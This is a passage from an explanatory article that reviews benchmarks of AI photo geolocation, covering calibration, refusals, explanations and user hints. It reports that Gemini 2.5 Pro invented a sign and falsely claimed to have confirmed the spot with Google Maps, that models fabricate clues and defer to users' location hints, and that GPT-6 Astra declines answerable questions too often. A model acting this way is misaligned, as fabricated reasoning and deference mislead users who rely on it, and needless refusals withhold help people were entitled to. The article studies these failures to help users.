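| Rocks and an invented flag in Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct |
| College dormitory room in California | Ohio State University, as a typical example | Right country only |
| Close-up of a lawn in Michigan | Pacific Northwest | Right country only |
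| Close-up of the Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges | Wrong country; the Mekong was fourth on its list |
| House in Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | About 850 km off |

o3's guesses for the plain and the rocks show that a model doesn't always need a landmark. The amount of detail in a picture is also a poor guide to how well a model can locate it. The house had far more visible features than the plain, but o3's guess for it was nearly five times as far off. Few places are as flat and empty as the Llano Estacado, while houses like that one stand in suburbs all over the American Midwest. Alexander looked up the street o3 had chosen and found it uncannily like the real one.

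This test used only six pictures, which one person chose to find the limits of a model. The picture of the plain came from Street View, so o3 may have seen it or its surroundings in training. Gorak Shep is on the trekking route to Everest Base Camp, so hikers have photographed the area many times, even if this photograph was new. A picture of an ordinary farm road would be a more representative test than either.

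Alexander also used a long prompt by the journalist Kelsey Piper. It instructed o3 to record what was visible before interpreting it, list five candidate regions and try to disprove the leading one. It also had o3 check whether anything was missing that should be present if the guess were right, the kind of evidence that models overlooked in the counting tests. Piper had found that the prompt improved o3's guesses considerably, but Alexander didn't run the same pictures without it.

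### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning should help most when a model has to combine several weak clues in a picture. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with EarthWhere, a benchmark in two parts. The country part has 500 panoramas, each with four possible answers, mostly neighbouring countries. The researchers removed pictures with giveaways such as national flags, then kept those on which human players had scored best. Most of the pictures therefore probably contain enough information to identify the country, though not in an obvious form.

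The best model on this part, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.4% of the time. Raising the reasoning effort from medium to high improved o3's score by 1.3 points. It lowered GPT-5's score by 2.5 points without web search and by 1.5 points with it. A score near 68% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points, so these changes are too small to show that longer reasoning helps or hurts.

The street part has 310 pictures with richer detail, taken from videos in which people explain how they located them. Going from low to medium effort raised the average score from 21.4% to 24.4% on pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili and from 74.2% to 78.6% on those from YouTube. High effort did not raise scores further.

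Longer reasoning can't make up for missing a clue, or for not knowing that flat, wide signposts are typical of Spain. It can also make a wrong guess more elaborate. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes how Grok mistook a photograph of a flood in Spain for one taken in Venice, and reports that later steps in a model's reasoning often build on an earlier mistake. In Qian and colleagues' test, one model worked out the right territory from a coastline, then rejected it after further reasoning.

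Di Gisi and colleagues varied the instructions instead of the effort setting. When they asked models to write out their reasoning step by step, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the exact place fell from 66% to 63%, and the country accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 76% to 49%. If the test had 41 pictures, as the percentages suggest, Gemini got one fewer right and Gemma got 11 fewer.

A third prompt told the models to think step by step but write only the answer. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the exact place rose from 51% to 63%. Di Gisi and colleagues conclude that writing out the steps lowers accuracy, while the reasoning itself is sound. Gemma's results fit this conclusion less well, since its country accuracy was still only 58% with the third prompt. The scores combine towns and countryside, so any benefit from reasoning could have come mostly from one or the other.

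### Searching the web

Search might even widen the gap, because a model can search for a shop's name much more easily than for the shape of a hill. In EarthWhere's street part, web search raised the average score from 21.4% to 22.8% on the Bilibili pictures and from 72.2% to 76.9% on the YouTube ones. In the country part, where clues were scarcer, it lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points and GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.2 points. For one of those pictures, GPT-4o answered correctly without search by using the trees and fence style, but it overlooked both when it could search.

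The two parts also use different questions. A web page can help a model less when it has to choose between four countries than when it has to name a street, so the number of clues in the pictures can't explain all of the difference in scores.

The Paper's fact-checkers noticed a similar pattern. For a seaside photograph from Chile, ChatGPT spotted a pier and found a government decree describing a pier, promenade and boathouses at Bahía Porvenir. The fact-checkers think search works well for such man-made features. When a photograph shows only hills, plants and a coastline, they prefer to read the picture directly, because a search that starts from the wrong place tends to turn up more evidence for that place. They also suspect that similar-looking natural scenes caused errors in Geo-sleuth, a tool that compares photographs with satellite and street images. They base these views on ten photographs,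 but their explanation is plausible.

Qian and colleagues also report a gap between regions. Without search, the ten models averaged 61.2% on the YouTube pictures, mostly from Europe and America, and 18.5% on the Bilibili ones, mostly from China. The paper describes the YouTube score as 42.7% higher, but the difference is 42.7 percentage points, and the YouTube score was more than three times as high. Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias in the models. Familiarity probably contributes, but different people made the two sets of videos, and the Chinese puzzles may have been harder.

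### Moving through Street View

In GeoGuesser Bench, Mao and colleagues let each model turn, zoom and move between Street View panoramas for up to 40 steps, without internet access. A model that starts on an empty road can therefore look for a signpost, as a GeoGuessr player would. Of the 282 tasks, 122 require coordinates, 80 require the name of a street, town, region or country, and 80 require the model to find, read or count something out of view at the start. The best scores were 62.5% on the place-name tasks and 35.0% on the object tasks.

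Being able to move didn't generally help models estimate coordinates. When Mao and colleagues stopped 13 models from moving, ten scored higher on the 80 locations the researchers had chosen themselves, and nine scored higher on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr World Cup finals. This was mainly because moving used up steps. Without movement, the share of attempts that reached the step limit with no answer fell from 19.1% to 4.5%.

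Doubling the limit to 80 steps gave a fairer test of how much movement helps, and about half the models did better with it than without it. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,805 points on the 80 locations when it could move and 4,556 when it could only look around, equivalent to errors of about 59 and 139 km. On the World Cup rounds, it did slightly better without moving.

Even this test may not favour rural roads. Neighbouring Street View panoramas are usually around ten metres apart, so 40 single moves would take a model about 400 metres. In a town it would pass many shopfronts over that distance, but in farmland it often wouldn't reach the next signpost. Mao and colleagues don't give separate scores for city centres and rural roads, which would show whether movement helps one more than the other.

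The World Cup rounds also allow a closer comparison with experts than Anthropic's, because people and models faced the same places. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to a 70 km error. Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352 with movement and 4,646 without it, or about 207 and 110 km. The players had only a minute but could mark a map, and taking the better of two guesses raises their average. Still, "superhuman" seems premature for Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 averaged only 2,821 points, but it ran out of steps and gave no answer in 15 of the 42 rounds. Assuming it answered the other 27, it averaged about 4,390 on them.

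Many of the other low scores also reflect how models explored. Mao and colleagues classified 865 failures from four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Qwen3.5. On the coordinate tasks, about 80% involved poor navigation or planning, while about 15% involved misreading or misinterpreting what was in view. Models could therefore score higher on this benchmark by planning better, without getting better at reading landscapes.

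Web search had a similar effect. It raised scores for seven of the 13 models on the World Cup rounds, but for only four on the other locations. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its World Cup score, from 2,016 to 3,999, largely because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps on searches and scored zero in all 42 rounds.

A test with partly hidden views comes closer to measuring how models cope with scarce clues. When Mao and colleagues removed the top or bottom half of every image, Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Stronger models generally lost less, which suggests that they can manage with fewer clues. But models could tilt the camera to see much of what was missing. This took extra steps, and some of the weaker models' losses must have come from running out of steps.

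### A smaller error or a smaller gap

These tests show that the best models' errors have fallen, but not whether the gap between urban and rural scenes has narrowed, because none of them compares both kinds of scene across older and newer models.

An overall score sets an upper limit on the gap. *GeoGuessBench*, an anonymous hobby project, gave 15 models four Street View images of each location. About half the locations were meant to be hard, such as unmarked rural roads and ambiguous towns. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country 95% of the time. Assuming half the locations were hard, the gap would be largest if all its mistakes were among them. It would then have scored 90% on the hard half and 100% on the rest, a gap of 10 points. GPT-4o scored 81% overall, so by the same reasoning its gap could be as large as 38 points.

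The largest possible gap has therefore shrunk, but GPT-4o's real gap may have been much smaller than 38 points. Gemini 3 Pro's average error was 134 km, so by the same calculation its average on the hard half was at most 268 km. That would be a good result for countryside. However, the project is a weak source because it describes 100 locations but ranks the models on 73, leaves out failed responses, and includes hard locations that aren't rural.

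A direct comparison needs separate urban and rural tests. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* describes a benchmark with both, using images from one GeoGuessr map of cities and another of the countryside. Most models are tested on about 100 images per map, though some expensive ones are tested on as few as 20. If a model named the right country for 90% of 100 urban images and 80% of 100 rural ones, the 10-point gap would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 20 images of each kind, the margin would be about 22 points. Showing that a newer model had halved the gap would take several hundred images of each kind. Anthropic's 6,000 photographs would probably be enough if someone labelled them urban or rural and scored the two groups separately.

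## Do models know when they are lost?

A guess that misses by 3,000 km does little harm if the model reports 20% confidence, because the user will look for other evidence before relying on it. If the model reports 95%, the user may put the guess in a news report without checking it. The largest misses tend to occur on plain rural scenes, so how much users can trust a model there depends partly on whether its confidence drops with its accuracy.

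### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Suppose a model names the country for each of 100 photographs and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Photographs | Right if calibrated | Actually right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 48 (80%) | 10 points |
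| 50% | 40 | 20 | 12 (30%) | 20 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It averages the differences, weighting each by its share of the photographs:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. This one is overconfident at both levels, but its confidence is still useful. A user who ignores the 50% answers cuts the error rate from 40% to 20%, but gets no location for 40 photographs. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence also has an ECE of 0, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

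A model can also have a low overall ECE and still be overconfident on rural scenes. Suppose its confidence is 80% for every picture in a test with equal numbers of urban and rural scenes, and it is right on 95% of the urban ones and 65% of the rural ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so its ECE is 0, but it is overconfident by 15 points on the rural scenes.

### Confidence on ordinary and nondescript pictures

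In IMAGEO-Bench, each model gave coordinates and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues found that higher ratings generally went with better accuracy for GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. But ratings from different models weren't comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest ratings and o3 the lowest, yet on the street set Gemini named the right city for 44.1% of the pictures and o3 for 42.0%. A user would have to test each model on pictures with known locations to learn what its ratings mean.

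A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so these results don't measure calibration in the strict sense. They also provide little evidence about nondescript images, because Li and colleagues manually removed pictures with no signs or other clear clues from the street set. They removed only 26, but a low rating would have mattered most on those pictures.

*TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing plain scenes. It used 1,455 photographs from 80 countries, avoiding landmarks and readable text as far as possible, and calculated the ECE of four models that have since been replaced.

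| Model | Right country | ECE for continent | ECE for country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3% | 0.021 | 0.054 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.1% | 0.042 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.3% | 0.076 | 0.125 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 53.5% | 0.098 | 0.142 |

All four models tended to be overconfident. Llama named the right country only 54% of the time, but its average confidence in its answer was about 68%, assuming all its errors in confidence were overconfidence. GPT-4o mini was the least accurate of the four but better calibrated than Qwen or Llama, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much to trust its confidence.

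According to Wasi and colleagues, errors of more than 1,000 km were disproportionately common in rural scenes and at the edges of towns. GPT-5 mini made errors that large on 17% of the pictures, and InternVL3-78B on 38%. But only 202 of the pictures are labelled "rural", and the ECE figures combine them with city streets, coasts, mountains and deserts, so we can't tell whether the models' confidence dropped as much as their accuracy did on country roads. The prompt also required an answer regardless of certainty and had no field for confidence, so the confidence scores may come from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which ordinary users never see.

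Countries that look alike are a particular problem. *GeoSEAN* (2026) describes a specialist system that chooses between the countries of Southeast Asia. Most of its correct answers had a confidence above 0.9, while the confidence of its wrong answers varied more, so ignoring everything below 0.9 would remove many mistakes. But some wrong answers also scored close to 0.9 or higher. The paper attributes this to tropical roadsides, vegetation and vehicles that look much the same in several countries.

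Training can improve a model's average calibration, but that doesn't guarantee a useful warning about a particular picture. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence score for what it sees and another for its reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) then tested whether these scores changed when parts of the model's written analysis did. The visual score stayed nearly the same in about 64–73% of cases for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, and in 70–79% after the calibration training. The score therefore seems to depend rather little on the written analysis. These experiments didn't involve geolocation, but a user who reads a careful-sounding analysis of a landscape shouldn't assume that the confidence score reflects it.

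### Declining to answer

A model can also warn the user by declining to answer, but whether it does depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five models to identify places in street photographs of cities. The models declined to name a building in 43.6% of responses when the answer form allowed it, but in only 1.6% when the form required a name. An app that requires coordinates will likewise get them even for a photograph of a bare field.

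Some of the newest models are good at flagging missing evidence, at least in satellite images. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about land-use changes and let them answer "insufficient evidence". Claude Opus 5.5 gave that answer in 35 of the 36 runs where it was correct, but Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 5.

Other models declined to answer too often. On recognition questions that had an answer, GPT-6 Astra declined in 38.8% of runs, mostly without having opened an image. When it did answer, it was right 98.0% of the time, so it was right in about 60% of all these runs. It declined 25 questions every time, yet Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly in all three attempts. A refusal may therefore mean that the model stopped looking too soon, not that the picture is uninformative.

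*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on spatial questions, some of them unanswerable because an object was hidden. It measured the share of each model's refusals that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused. No model scored above 55% on both. Nobody seems to have run such a test on photographs of countryside, where "somewhere in the northern forest" may be the best answer available.

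A map of possible places, like the one Dufour and colleagues' system produces, would often be more useful than a refusal. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) points out that even a picture of a suburban street can fit many places around the world.

### Explanations that don't match the picture

Without a reliable confidence score, a user may judge an answer by its explanation. Talreja and colleagues tested whether models' explanations refer to the evidence experts use. Their three expert GeoGuessr players wrote 800 "reasoning chains" for the 500 Street View scenes. Each chain lists clues and where they occur, usually from the broadest clue to the most specific, and ends with a location.

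To score a model, a language model compared each point in its chain with the whole expert chain and gave it up to 100 for similarity. The average is the chain's precision. The same comparison in the other direction, from each expert point to the model's chain, gives its recall. The final score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that makes four points scoring 90, 60, 0 and 0 has a precision of 37.5. If the expert's three points score 90, 60 and 0 against the model's, recall is 50 and F1 is about 43, which is close to the best model's average.

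| Who wrote the chain | F1 | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with one another | 56.7 | 90.0–97.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 24.0 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.4 | 64.4% |
| Language model told the city but not shown the picture | 18.1 | – |

The quality of a model's explanations doesn't show how accurate it is. Qwen3-VL-8B named the right country nearly two-thirds of the time, but its explanations scored only about 4 points higher than ones written without the picture. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same F1, although Gemini's country accuracy was 13 points higher.

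F1 measures how well a model's clues agree with an expert's, not whether they are true. Experts can cite different clues that are all in the picture, which is why they scored only 56.7 against one another. The judge also received only text, so a model could gain points by inventing a clue that the expert happened to mention. Talreja and colleagues tried a judge that received the picture, but its scores correlated less well with human grading (0.50 instead of 0.69).

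The stronger evidence comes from the models' reasoning chains, in which even the best models invented writing, buildings and roadside equipment. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported faint Cyrillic letters on a bus stop, matched them to the Ukrainian town of Zolotonosha and wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, although it had no access to Google Maps. The photograph was indeed from Ukraine, so someone who checked only the country would have found the answer correct and might have trusted the rest.

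Models can also misinterpret a real clue. Gemini described a white roadside post with an orange reflector as the most definitive sign that a road was in Germany, but the road was in Czechia. *GeoAgent* found a similar problem in Southeast Asia, where models correctly mentioned tropical plants and motorcycle traffic but placed 23% of the Thai locations in Vietnam.

Fluency is a poor warning sign because a model produces the explanation in the same way as the answer, by continuing the text with something likely. In many of the low-scoring chains, the model named the location before giving evidence. Once "Germany" is in the text, German road furniture is a likely continuation, whether or not the picture shows any, so the explanation can be as detailed for a wrong country as for the right one. A reader can check whether a sign is there on a city street, but the supposed clue on a country road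 may be a blurred post in the distance, and the reader may not know which countries use such posts.

As Jay and colleagues warned, an explanation may also omit the clues that decided the answer. When Xu and colleagues removed the Tiffany & Co. shopfront from the picture of Columbus, Ohio, o3 gave another coherent explanation for the same location, using the remaining clues. That may have been sound reasoning, since those clues were real, but either explanation on its own would have looked complete.

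One possible remedy is to give the model written rules about clues and make it tie each claim to something visible. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a system, built from expert players' reasoning. On the scenes from Talreja and colleagues, the rules raised the share of guesses within 200 km from 24.4% to 34.2%, but F1 rose only from 56.9 to 60.3. Those F1 scores shouldn't be compared with the experts' 56.7, because even the weaker systems in the 2026 study score far higher than comparable models do in Talreja and colleagues' study.

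### Hints and false claims

Zhang and Wang's study began when one of them asked a model to identify a building in a travel photograph, and the model named a more famous one a few hundred metres away. Most geolocation tests would count that as an excellent guess because it falls within their smallest radius, even though it was the wrong building.

They then tested how models use a hint from the user. They gave five models street photographs from 109 sites in 30 cities and added the sentence "I took this photo near X" to the question. X was always a real place between 0.5 and 6 km away. A language model had rated each X by how often people would use it to say where they are.

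The models named X itself as the location in about a quarter of their answers, and the kind of hint made little difference. They repeated well-known reference points 24.4% of the time and obscure ones 22.9%, and the nearest group of hints 27.4% of the time and the farthest group 24.6%. But moving the hint from 0.5 to 6 km away made the average error about 2.8 times as large.

Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a model can't tell from a place's name how far away it is, but they fault the models for treating obscure and well-known reference points alike. That criticism is less convincing, because an ideal guesser might reasonably give the obscure hint more weight. Someone who says "near" an obscure chapel may well be standing beside it, while "near the Bastille" can cover a whole district.

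Models relied more on the hint at sites that were harder to locate. At sites they could usually locate without a hint, the typical error was 24–69% of the distance to X, depending on how far away X was, so they were using the picture to correct the hint. At the harder sites, the typical error equalled the distance to X for all but the farthest hints, so the models were in effect giving X as their answer. Warning the models that the user might be mistaken raised accuracy by 3.9 points at the easy sites, but by only 0.5 points at the hard ones, which could be chance.

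Asking for more evidence didn't help either. Zhang and Wang had three of the models fill in a checklist of infrastructure, plants, buildings, writing and terrain before answering, with "not visible" as an option. The models filled it in properly, but the checklist couldn't add clues to the picture, and accuracy at the hard sites didn't change at all. A reader would have seen a full list of evidence beside an answer that only repeated the hint.

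In a second experiment, the models had to say whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. When it was not, the named place was up to 6 km away.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False acceptances with confidence of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
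| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |
| All five | 69.9% | 37.7% | 83.8% |

Opus 5 is the only one whose confidence would let a user filter out most of the false acceptances, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. To separate skill from caution, Zhang and Wang used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

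The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that accepts true and false claims at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is. Accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones gives a d′ of about 1. When the false place was 150–300 metres away, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.68. At 3–6 km, Gemini scored 2.36 and Opus 5 scored 1.95.

The models were much better at rejecting large errors. When Zhang and Wang replaced the photograph with one from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims. But all of these pictures came from dense, walkable city districts. A photograph of a dirt road might fit a false claim that it was taken on another continent, and the experiment can't show how often models would accept such a claim.

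### Using a model on unfamiliar pictures

A model's score on pictures full of landmarks and signs doesn't apply to pictures of remote roads. Suppose a model names the right country for 95% of urban pictures and 60% of rural ones. On a test that is 80% urban, it scores 88%. The same model would score 63.5% for an aid organization whose pictures are 90% rural. If the test reported a separate score for each kind of scene, the organization could calculate this in advance.

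Fame matters among cities too. In *GeoAgent*, Gemini 3.0 Flash averaged 71.5% accuracy on panoramas from the most visited cities and 47.3% on those from the least visited. A model can have a small median error and still make some very large errors, so a user also needs to know how large the worst ones are and which scenes cause them. Testing the model on a few dozen photographs with known locations from the user's own area would give a rough idea of both, and of whether the model is less confident about the pictures it gets wrong.

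Even a model that does well on such a trial will make some confident errors, which only evidence from outside the model can catch. Suppose a newsroom receives a picture of a damaged house, said to be in a particular village. Zhang and Wang's results suggest that if a fact-checker names the village in the question, the model may repeat it, especially if the scene is plain. It is safer to ask for several possible locations without mentioning the claim, and then compare the road layout, roofs and hills with satellite images or other people's photographs. Investigators such as Bellingcat's need the exact spot, which they can confirm through this comparison but not from a model's explanation. If the picture shows only a wall and a field, there may be nothing to compare, and the location remains unverified however confident the model's answer is.

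A robot has a harder problem, because it may act on a wrong location before anyone notices. In the tests by Waheed and colleagues, GPT-4o usually placed the private Italian photographs within 200 km but never within 25 km. A guess like that might help a robot choose which regional map to search, but it isn't precise enough to identify the track the robot is on.

Driving farther for a better view isn't a dependable check either. *GeoAgent* found that rounds ending in the right city had started with a median error of 847 km, compared with 2,341 km for those that failed, and that extra steps rarely corrected a bad first guess. Without the eight-step limit, Claude Haiku 4.5's mean error rose from 2,181 to 3,162 km. Driving gave the model new views, but the same model still interpreted them, with its earlier guess in context. Satellite positioning, or a match against a stored map, would be a more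 independent check.

*Towards Generative Location Awareness for Disaster Response* (2025) describes a system that, like Dufour and colleagues' system, first estimates how likely a photograph is to come from each part of the world and scores the photograph's localizability. It then searches the likely areas with a slower, more precise method that compares the photograph with stored images. If the likely areas lie on two continents, the system can search both.

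A robot also needs a rule for when searching won't help. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, instructs models not to guess if the critical evidence is hidden, blurred, too small or missing. On a featureless track with no satellite signal, a robot that followed this rule would stop and ask its operator. This would take time, but much less than crossing the wrong valley using the wrong map.
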